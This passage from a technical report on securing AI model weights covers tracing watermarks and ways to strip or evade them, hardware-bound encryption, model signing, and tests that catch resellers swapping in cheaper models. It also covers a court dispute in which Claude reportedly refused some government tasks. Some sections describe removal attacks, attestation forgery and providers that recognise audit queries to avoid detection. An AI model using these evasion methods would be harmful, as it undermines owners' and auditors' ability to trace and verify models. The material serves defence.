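*Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis* (Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González) measured how often this happens in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, trained jointly by 100 data owners. Each owner's copy learned its own set of answers, taken from a Tardos code, to 1,000 images of random noise. With ordinary training, the copies learned all their answers, but merged copies broke the assumption so often that tracing failed. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training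 spread the marks over more of the weights. The researchers could then trace combinations of up to ten copies, even after fine-tuning and the removal of 80 percent of the weights.

A digit recogniser is tiny compared with a language model, and Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González say it is an open question whether their approach is practical for complex networks. *BlackCATT* (2026) extends the idea by training the copies to account for collusion and adjusting the shared prompts during training. PPMoE also assigns its digits with a Tardos-style code, and its resistance to averaging depends on the length of the code and the number of customers.

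Nasery and colleagues use a simpler code for language models. They put each secret pair in each recipient's copy with a probability of 24.3 percent. To trace a model, the producer sends it all the prompts. For each pair that works, every recipient whose copy contains that pair gets a point, and the producer accuses the recipient with the most points. In a test with 2,048 pairs and 2,048 recipients, each copy contained about 500 pairs. When three recipients colluded, the method almost always identified one of them.

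If the three colluders run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, only the pairs in all three copies still work, about 29 of the 2,048. Each colluder scores 29 points, while an innocent recipient scores about 7. With five colluders, only one or two pairs would be in every copy, far too few to identify anyone. The number of pairs that Nasery and colleagues have proved sufficient grows with 2^K × K^(K+1) for K colluders, so going from three to five multiplies it by about 770. The same step multiplies the length of Tardos's code by less than three.

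They consider this acceptable because running K copies side by side costs K times as much as running one, so large groups won't find it worthwhile. That is true of colluders who compare the copies' answers, but colluders who average the weights get a single model that costs no more to run than one copy.

### Making combined copies useless

Fei and colleagues try to stop averaging altogether. After setting a customer's mark, they shuffle the channels of the added module, rescale them and flip some of their signs, in a different way for each customer. Rearrangements of this kind make a weak mark on their own, and they don't change the images a copy produces. But they put corresponding weights in different places in different copies, so averaging the copies combines unrelated numbers.

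The researchers measured the damage with FID, an error score that is lower for more realistic images. Averaging two ordinary marked copies left the FID at about 23, and averaging two rearranged copies raised it to 79. Even a blend of 90 percent of one copy and 10 percent of the other produced badly degraded images. So did picking each weight at random from one of the copies, or always taking the larger of the two.

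This protection doesn't need a long code, so it suits 48-bit marks. But it doesn't identify anyone, since the mark in the ruined model still matches each colluder's at only about 75 percent. It also doesn't affect colluders who keep their copies intact and compare the outputs, and it can't be used where copies must stay compatible, as in the joint training that Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González study.

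Its main weakness may be that colluders could undo the rearrangement before averaging. Guo and colleagues routinely restore shuffled rows in the embedding table by matching each one to the most similar row of the original model. If colluders could line up two image models this way, they could average them as easily as if the copies had not been rearranged. Fei and colleagues analyse how hard this would be, but the attacks in their main experiments combine the copies without lining them up first.

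### Fine-tuning, compression and deliberate removal

The Miqu file was quantised, so a mark that can't survive rounding would be of little use in a leak like that one. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, compared three marks that a producer can check by queries. One consisted of eight pairs made of random characters, and another of 1,024 Perinucleus pairs. The third was their own, which makes the model slightly prefer certain words, chosen by a secret key, when someone writes to it in French. They tried to detect each mark five times after each change to Llama-3.1-8B:

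| What the deployer does | Eight random-character pairs | 1,024 Perinucleus pairs | French word preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds weights to 8 bits | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rounds weights to 4 bits | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Removes 20% of the weights | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Removes 50% of the weights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fine-tunes all weights on general instructions | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
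| Has another model reword the answers | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

(The rows on removal use a method called Wanda, and the instructions are a public dataset called Alpaca.)

The result for Perinucleus is surprising, because Nasery and colleagues also fine-tuned a marked model on Alpaca and found that 77 percent of 1,024 pairs survived, and more than 60 percent of 8,192. Gloaguen and colleagues recorded only whether the number of correct answers passed a threshold, so some pairs may have survived even where they reported a zero. But 77 percent would pass any sensible threshold, so far fewer pairs must have survived in their test. Gloaguen and colleagues started from a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, while Nasery and colleagues used the base version, and the details of the fine-tuning may also have differed. A producer would need to test its own model before relying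 on either figure.

The French mark lasts longer because it is spread across many replies. Each reply contains a faint statistical signal, and the checker adds up the signal from 1,000 replies of up to 200 tokens, which costs a few dollars at most. The mark survived fine-tuning on French conversations. Someone who knew the secret could evade the check by refusing all questions in French, but would lose French-speaking customers. Gloaguen and colleagues designed the mark to prove ownership, so every copy has the same one. A producer could give each recipient a different key, but this would require a separate training run for each copy, and such marks may not survive averaging as well as they survive fine-tuning.

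The random-character pairs did fairly well in the table, but a deployer can spot them easily. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, describe a general trade-off: strange prompts make durable marks, while marks made with natural prompts are more easily lost when someone trains the model further or merges it with another. They measured perplexity, a score for how unexpected a text is to a language model. Random-character prompts scored about 1,050, compared with 48 and 166 for two sets of ordinary prompts, so a simple filter could block them. Natural-sounding prompts from another method scored 86.

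For image models, Fei and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the bits still matched after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, above their threshold of 41 of 48 bits. Just over 90 percent also matched after the images were cropped or saved as JPEG files. When an attacker bypassed the marked module, the match fell to 51 percent, no better than chance, but image quality worsened, with the FID rising from 24 to 185, so the attacker would have to repair the model before using it.

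Replacing the decoder may be an easier way to remove this mark, because the mark exists only there. Stable Diffusion v2, the model in these tests, has a public unmarked decoder that anyone could swap in. The method is safer for a producer that has never released an unmarked decoder compatible with its model. If a mark has been removed, the producer can still use a lineage test to show that the leaked model descends from its own, but not which recipient leaked it.

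### Using a mark in a dispute

To convince a court with secret pairs, the producer must reveal at least some of them. The accused can then share those pairs with others and train the model to forget them. Nasery and colleagues recommend treating every pair as public once the producer has used it. If each check takes 1,024 pairs, a model with 24,576 pairs allows 24 checks, or fewer if fine-tuning has erased some.

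In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues propose a mark that doesn't wear out in this way. A program kept separate from the model, so that it doesn't leak with it, scrambles ordinary text with a secret key, and the producer trains the model to recover the original. Seeing a few scrambled prompts and their answers doesn't reveal the rest. The test accepts answers that are close enough, so the accused can't defeat it by changing a few words. In tests on 12 language models against more than ten kinds of attack, the method verified ownership every time.

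In a dispute, the judge runs this program on text that a trusted registry has kept and sends the results to the suspect service, so the producer can't invent a match. But because the scrambled prompts look like gibberish, a pirate service could refuse to answer them unless a court ordered it to. A producer would probably need natural-looking pairs to find the service, and could keep the scrambled ones for the trial.

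## Binding weights to approved hardware

A recipient watermark helps only after a leak. To prevent leaks, a producer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine that keeps the weights hidden from its operator. The deployer can then run the model on its own premises without holding a readable copy.

A processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so encrypting the file on disk isn't enough. Methods for calculating on encrypted numbers exist but are still too slow for large models. The scheme therefore depends on protected memory, which even the machine's operating system can't read.

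### From encrypted file to running model

The following steps are based on the reference design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic. Step 5 adds to that design an expiry date like the one on a chip licence.

1. The producer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts that key with a second key, which stays on a key server. The deployer receives the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
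2. The deployer's machine starts a loader, a program that decrypts and runs the model, in protected memory. The loader creates a temporary key pair, and the machine signs a statement containing the loader's hash and the temporary public key.
3. The key server checks the signature, the hash and the machine's identity. If they match the licence, it encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only that loader can open it.
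4. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link.
5. Before the permission expires, the loader must send a new statement. Otherwise it erases the weights and the data key.
6. The key server logs each release, for example "copy 17, Bank A, server 4, released 3 March, expires 17 March".

The key server should check for specific devices, not just a type of device. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a private chat system that confirms the server has a real H100. This check is enough to protect a user's messages, but a producer who accepted any H100 would also release the key to a smuggled one.

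The table shows what happens if someone clones the machine's disk and software, moves the machine or disconnects it:

| Stage | Cloned | Moved | Cut off from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | Useless without the key | Still encrypted | Still encrypted |
| Attestation | Fails, because the clone has a different device key | Passes, unless the producer also checks location | Can't reach the key server |
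| Key release | The original's key won't open on the clone | Needs a new release after the power goes off | No new copy can start |
| Running model | The clone can't read the original's protected memory | Loses the readable weights when the power goes off | Runs until the permission expires |
| Renewal | Only the original can renew | Same as attestation | Stops at expiry |
| Log | Shows a refused request | Shows a restart, and perhaps a new network address | Shows when the copy should have stopped |

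The length of each permission involves the same trade-off as the length of a chip licence. Suppose a permission lasts 14 days and the loader renews it every seven. An honest deployer who loses the connection has at least seven days to restore it, but if the producer stops granting renewals, the model keeps running for another seven to 14 days. Like a licensed chip, the loader also needs a clock that the deployer can't set back.

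### The key server and the loader

The most convenient place for the key server is the producer's account with the cloud company that hosts the model. But an attacker who takes over an administrator's account could change the access rules and decrypt the weights, and the cloud company could bypass the rules. The producer can run its own key server instead, but then has to secure it and make sure it checks the signed statements correctly.

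A third option is to run the key server in protected memory too, so the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels for model weights, which cover attacks by states, effectively require this. Such a server is hard to build because protected memory may lose its contents when the machine restarts. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline until a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

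The loader handles readable weights, so a bug or a debug mode left on could leak them. It also handles the deployer's prompts, so the producer and deployer each have reason to distrust a loader the other built. Both should be able to read its source code, build it themselves and confirm that they get the same program. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* likewise argues that attestation must be mutual.

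The producer also has to remove old loaders from the approved list. Otherwise, a deployer could start a version with a known flaw, obtain the key in the normal way and use the flaw to copy the weights. A deployer who can forge the server's signed statement, as researchers did in the TEE.fail attack, doesn't need a flawed loader, because the key server would send the key to any program the deployer chose.

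### Models already running this way

The best-known example is Google's Gemini, which Google Cloud offers in customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, on servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the service supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs and gives customers audit logs.

Nvidia's announcements mostly present this as protection for the customer's data. Hecht's *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* emphasises patient records, financial transactions and classified information. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* adds that model owners can guard against unauthorised access and tampering. None of this shows how well the weights would be protected from a determined customer with the server in its own building.

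*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* quotes Dave Driggers of the cloud firm Cirrascale on another version. He says that his company or the customer owns the hardware and that it is "completely outside of Google". An air-gapped server has no outside network connection, so it can't get a key from Google each time it starts. A component on the site must hold the key or be able to recover it, and the producer can't monitor that component or shut it off remotely.

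In its *Security Model*, the Canadian developer Cohere is more open about the limits of its encrypted model service. It says that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, remain a risk, as do attacks by someone who can probe the chips. The company that operates the infrastructure can also stop the service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the reference design as research and is not evidence that Anthropic's own models run this way.

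Encrypted models are also common on phones. Apple lets app developers encrypt a model, and the phone fetches the key from Apple's servers when the app first loads the model. But Zhichuang Sun and colleagues, in *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), used unsophisticated methods to extract models from 66 percent of the mobile apps that tried to protect them.

Protection slows data-centre GPUs only slightly. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical language-model queries on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data between the main processor and the GPU, and a model moves little data between them once it has loaded. Loading takes longer because all the weights must cross the encrypted link. At 4 gigabytes per second, a 140-gigabyte model would take 35 seconds. Nvidia advertises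 that its Blackwell GPUs run at nearly the same speed with protection on or off.

### Locking a model to a machine's behaviour

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes locks that need neither a key server nor protected memory. In a "hard" lock, the approved machine derives the key from its own physical or numerical behaviour and uses it to unscramble the weights. A small image classifier locked this way was 95.4 percent accurate with the right key and 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing, with a wrong one.

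Clifford and colleagues considered three sources for the key:

| Source of the key | Which machines share it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles needed for a series of additions | GPUs of the same or a related model | At most 20 bits | Few possible keys |
| Rounding errors in a calculation | GPUs of the same model with the same software version | Not yet measured | A software update can change the key |
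| Memory contents at start-up, a kind of PUF | Can be a single chip | More than 256 bits | Needs firmware support that doesn't exist yet |

A 20-bit key has about a million possible values. Testing each one on the small classifier took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on how the weights were scrambled, so one processor could try them all in 4 to 33 days. Each guess would take longer with a large model. But an attacker may not need to guess, since anyone with the right type of GPU can run the additions and count the cycles. Different types can also give the same count, as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 did.

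Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker has the scrambled weights but no physical access to an approved machine. The locks therefore suit a producer worried about outsiders stealing the file. A dishonest deployer has an approved machine and could copy the weights from its memory after the machine unscrambles them. The researchers say none of their locks provides security on its own.

Their "soft" locks leave the model usable but make it inaccurate or slow on other hardware. Some chips run a model faster after someone has removed many of its weights (pruning) or stored them in a particular number format. The producer fine-tunes the model to work well in an approved form and badly in another, by minimising

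L_a + λ(ε − L_u)²

Here L_a is the model's error in the approved form, L_u is its error in the unapproved form, ε is the high error the producer wants in that form, and λ sets how much the second goal matters. In one test, an image classifier was 93 percent accurate in its approved form but only about 10 percent accurate after someone removed a quarter of its weights.

Other results were less consistent. A lock meant to separate two 8-bit number formats cut accuracy to about 50 percent in the approved format, only 6 or 7 points above the other format. Retraining for about five passes through the data restored most of the accuracy of classifiers locked against 50 percent pruning, but it didn't fully undo locks against lighter pruning. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less compute than retraining, also broke some locks.

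A thief can also imitate the approved hardware in software. Doing so roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights, from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second in one test and from 3,505 to 1,865 in another. Paying for twice as many GPU-hours still costs much less than training a frontier model. A thief who has the same Nvidia chips as the producer's customers doesn't need to imitate the hardware.

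### Weights that need a secret

Hard locks restore the original weights before use, which gives an attacker a chance to copy them. HPNN, a method by Abhishek Chakraborty and colleagues, avoids this by making a secret key part of training. The finished weights give correct results only on a chip that holds the key and uses it in its calculations. Someone who copied the weights from the chip's memory would still have a model that doesn't work properly.

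HPNN needs a chip built for it, so a producer couldn't use it on the H100s customers already own. If all the chips share one key, a thief who extracts it from one chip can unlock every copy. A thief could also try to repair the weights by retraining them without the key, as Clifford and colleagues did with their soft locks. For a large language model, the cost of this retraining matters more than how badly the stolen weights perform at first.

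### Keeping part of the model on the producer's server

A producer can also keep a few of the model's layers and let the deployer run the rest. For every token, the deployer's machine sends its intermediate results to the producer, whose server runs the missing layers and returns the output. The deployer never receives a complete model, so this works even without protected memory.

The main drawback is delay. If a model produces 50 tokens per second, or one every 20 milliseconds, adding a 20-millisecond round trip to the producer for each token cuts the speed to 25 tokens per second, even if the producer's calculations take no time. If each token's intermediate results consist of 8,192 two-byte numbers, a 10,000-token prompt requires sending about 164 megabytes in each direction. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, that adds at least 1.3 seconds each way.

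A lost connection also stops the model at once, whereas a machine with a 14-day permission could keep running. The producer may be able to reconstruct prompts from the intermediate results, which would expose the data that a bank wanted to keep private by running the model on its premises.

The protection may also be temporary, because the deployer sees all of the missing layers' inputs and outputs and can use them to train a replacement. Withholding more layers makes this harder but moves more of the computing to the producer. Beyond some point, it would be simpler for the producer to sell access to the whole model over the internet.

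### After readable weights escape

Encryption no longer protects the weights once someone has a readable copy. The producer can refuse to renew the original deployer's permission, but the leaked copy runs without it. Only watermarks and lineage tests can still help identify the copy.

Giving each deployer a different data key doesn't change this, because every key decrypts the same model. If 200 deployers each independently have a 1 percent chance per year of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A producer with many on-premises customers should therefore put a recipient watermark in each copy before encrypting it. The producer can then use the log to see which machines ran the leaked copy.

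The producer's own storage may be an easier target than any deployer's. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the scheme. They add that a thief can keep an encrypted file for years, until someone steals the key or breaks the encryption.

### The deployer's side

A deployer whose model needs a new permission every two weeks depends on the producer to stay in business, keep its key server running and remain willing to serve that deployer. A contract can reduce the risk, for example by requiring long notice before withdrawal or by having a third party hold a key in case the producer goes bankrupt. Some customers may still reject the dependency, and a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) shows how strongly a customer can object.

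In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A department memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

A producer could disable a model by withdrawing its key, but Anthropic had no such key. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats as undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude once it runs on the department's systems. Anthropic also can't see the department's prompts, and could enforce its usage terms there only as a contract. To change the model, Anthropic must supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The court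 ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), while the law in the California case refers to "an adversary". The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

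The DC Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might not work as expected (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The majority noted that Claude had refused some tasks for government users. In a case that the California court examined, the health agency CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to resolve the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. An Anthropic executive had questioned that use, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told the department that Anthropic had no objection.

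Anthropic argues that its restrictions reflect what Claude can do safely and reliably, and that military decisions belong to the department. It offered to help the department switch suppliers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building in safety restrictions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argues for the deployer in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will work.

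On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation was still in force in mid-November.

If the ruling stands, a producer will find it hard to sell the US military a model whose key the producer can withdraw. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says that, under the court's reading, a supplier can be a risk without acting maliciously. The power to limit a function the government needs can be enough, and a key server gives the producer far more direct power than training does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether even a cloud provider that threatened to cut off a customer for unpaid bills would now count as a risk.

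The department could run the key server itself, so that Anthropic couldn't stop the model. Encryption would still protect the weights from outside thieves, but the department could give itself the key, and Anthropic would have to trust it not to copy the weights.

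## Checking that a model is the genuine one

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter topped Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had released in April for finding and removing personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Within 18 hours, the repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer, the security firm that reported it, considers these numbers almost certainly inflated (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns.

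The repository's description nearly copied OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's documentation, but it told users to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The code that started the theft was in a function called "_verify_checksum_integrity", so a deployer should never rely on a check that comes with the download. Hugging Face removed the repository. HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six other repositories, one of them named after DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

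### How model signing works

Anyone can copy a name or a description, but not a producer's digital signature. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). It works as follows, according to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and the documentation of OpenSSF's tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*:

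1. The producer's signing tool computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens).
2. The tool lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged. If the producer uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the tool also publishes the signature in a public log.
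5. Before loading the model, the deployer's tool checks the signature and the signer's identity, recomputes every hash and compares the results with the manifest.

A producer can sign a model with its own long-lived key or use Sigstore, so that it has no long-lived key to guard. With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account, such as a company email account, and receives a certificate that links a temporary key to that account for a few minutes. An entry in Sigstore's public log shows that the signer used the key during that time. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it didn't make.

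The deployer has to tell the tool whose signature to expect. In Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the command for checking a model includes the signer's claimed identity and the login service that confirms it. The deployer should get these details from the producer's website or contract, not from the repository. The people behind Open-OSS could also have signed their files, and the signature would have been valid for their own account, though not for OpenAI's.

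Nvidia signs every model in its NGC Catalog with OMS, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. The catalogue marks these models with a "Signed" badge. HiddenLayer lists Google's model site Kaggle as another adopter. If a producer doesn't sign its models, hashes on its website are a weaker substitute, because anyone who takes over the website can change both the files and the hashes.

### An altered file and a compressed model

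Suppose a producer signs a model with four files, and someone later changes one line of the tokenizer. (The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.)

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the deployer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| tokenizer.json | 02b9… | e58d… |
| weights-1 | 9fa0… | 9fa0… |
| weights-2 | 41d7… | 41d7… |

The tool rejects the model because the second row doesn't match. If the attacker writes the new hash into the manifest, the producer's signature is no longer valid. If the attacker then signs the new manifest, the signature won't be the producer's.

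The attacker could also leave the four files unchanged and add a malicious script. The tool rejects extra files unless the deployer tells it to ignore them, which NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* advises against for production releases without a documented reason. An older version that the producer signed would still pass, even if it has a known flaw, so the deployer should also check the version.

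If another company compresses a genuine model by quantising it to four bits, the hashes of both weights files change. The check then fails just as it would after sabotage, even though nobody has tampered with the model.

The simplest solution is for the producer to sign its own compressed version. Otherwise, the deployer can download the signed original, repeat the compression with the same software and settings, and compare hashes. This comparison works only if the software produces an identical file every time.

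### Records of derivation and component lists

A signed provenance record describes how someone made a file. A company that compresses a producer's model could sign a record containing the original's hash, the software and settings it used, and the compressed model's hash. The deployer would check the producer's signature on the original and the company's signature on the record. The company could still lie about what it did. The stricter levels of SLSA, a set of industry guidelines for software supply chains, address this by having the service that builds the file sign the record instead of the developer.

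A component list, or bill of materials, names the datasets, base models and software that went into a model. If researchers find a flaw in a base model, a bank that runs 40 models can look up which of them were built on it.

All of these records can use the same signed format as OMS, according to ralphbean in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page. But OpenSSF's tool may not create provenance records yet, because *signing ml artifacts*, a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes support for them as a goal for future releases.

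### Models that the buyer only rents

A customer of a hosted model receives only its answers, so they have no model files to hash. The provider controls the model name returned with each answer, so *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) treats that name as a claim. Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models usually named only their family and developer, and gave their size or level of compression correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also instruct a model to give a false name.

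Resellers have a clear motive to substitute cheaper models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. Eleven endpoints didn't match the advertised model.

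In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one failure on average, so the 11 failures are strong evidence that something was wrong at many of the endpoints tested. They are weaker evidence of which model was running. Four of them matched a larger or newer model from the same family, and substituting one would hardly save a reseller money. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics test, where a model that small would probably have done much worse.

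An endpoint can also pass the check and still perform worse than the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, but it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84 percent on Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

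A buyer with access to a trusted copy of the model can compare its answers with the provider's. For an open model, the buyer can run the published weights. For a closed model, the buyer has to use the producer's own service for the comparison.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected ten answers to each of 25 prompts from both sources and counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, while answers from different sources agree at only 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, and it would be close to zero if the models were the same. To see how large it could get by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sources many times and recalculates it each time.

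In simulations with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77 percent for changes such as compression and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. But when Cai and colleagues used the method, they detected 8-bit compression of smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, so passing the test is weak evidence that a model is uncompressed.

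A provider can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. Honest providers also differ in their settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, separate the two effects by noting that a change of settings shifts all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few that don't fit. Their test needs the weights of the advertised model. It gives each answer a score

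z = (S − E)/√V

where S is how surprising the answer's tokens are to the advertised model, and E and V are the mean and variance that S would have if that model had written the answer. The test finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one setup, it flagged an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers did. If a provider substitutes 10 percent of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model, and 8 of them have to stand out.

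Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints, and the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent. At that rate, a customer who ran the test monthly would have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and should therefore repeat a failed test before complaining. With 200 requests, the test caught 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which it almost never caught in one setup. Three endpoints that openly served a 4-bit version of the Qwen model also passed the test in nearly every audit.

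Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a test called IRIS that doesn't need the weights. It asks the model for random digits or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. If a fraction ε of requests goes to a substitute, and a share q of the substitute's answers gives it away, the number of requests needed to catch it with probability 1 − δ is about

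ln(1/δ)/(εq)

For 10 percent substitution, q = 0.9 and a 95 percent chance of detection, the formula gives 34 requests. In tests on commercial models, the researchers needed roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 requests for substitution rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent. The formula assumes that the genuine model almost never gives such answers. If the two models are similar, the number of requests grows with 1/ε² instead, so halving the substitution rate quadruples it.

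The tests in this table faced different tasks, so their detection rates can't be ranked against each other:

| Test | Requests | False alarms | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | 5%, by design | 77% (median) for a fully altered model |
| API-TAIL | 200 | At most 6.9% | At least 69% in 13 of 16 setups, at 10% substitution |
| IRIS | 80 | 1.7% | 85% on average at 30% substitution, leaving out pairs that are hard to tell apart |

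A buyer who is satisfied that the model is genuine at the start can check for later changes much more cheaply. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts to which a model gives two different first words about equally often, even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model usually makes it favour one of the two words. They send each of five such prompts three times. Getting the same word all three times for every prompt suggests that the model has changed, because an unchanged model would do this for a quarter of the prompts on average, but for all five in only about one in 1,000 checks.

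Checks over 23 days detected lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed that the provider had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year, but they can't show that the model was genuine when the checks began.

### Providers that recognise a test

A provider that recognises test questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Requests for random digits are easy to spot. Wu and colleagues point out that keeping the questions secret only delays the problem, because the questions can leak or the provider can learn them from repeated audits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test designed to be harder to spot, which works with ordinary user prompts, as API-TAIL does. But Mei and colleagues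 found that their version of this rival test never detected 10 percent substitution with 200 requests.

Even a reliable difference in outputs doesn't prove that a provider is cheating. Zhang, Zhang and Qin could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open model, apparently because the providers used different compression and software. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, API-TAIL flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions to each request. A buyer should therefore ask a flagged provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

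Cai and colleagues see protected hardware as a possible way to prove that a model is genuine. A provider could load the model in protected memory and give customers an attestation that includes the hash of the weights. Customers could then compare the hash with the producer's signed manifest. The provider would have to cooperate, and customers would have to trust processors whose protections researchers have already broken with physical attacks.

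### What a signature does not show

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. NVIDIA makes this point about agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts for AI agents that it also signs with OMS. It tells developers to scan skills before signing them. Scanning can find a malicious script like the one in the Open-OSS repository, but it is unlikely to find harmful behaviour trained into a model's weights. A producer might unknowingly sign such a model.

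A signature also doesn't show that the signer had the right to distribute the model. Anyone who downloaded the leaked Mistral model could have signed it under their own name, and the check would have passed. The date in a public log doesn't establish ownership either, because someone who leaks a model before its release can sign it before the producer does. A company can also sign a model that it secretly derived from another firm's weights, and only a comparison of the two models could reveal where it came from.

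## Detecting that weights have been copied

A thief who copies model weights has to move a very large file, and the company holding the weights can slow the transfer and watch for it. If the weights get out anyway, the producer can compare its own weights with those of a model it suspects is a copy.

### Limiting the data that can leave

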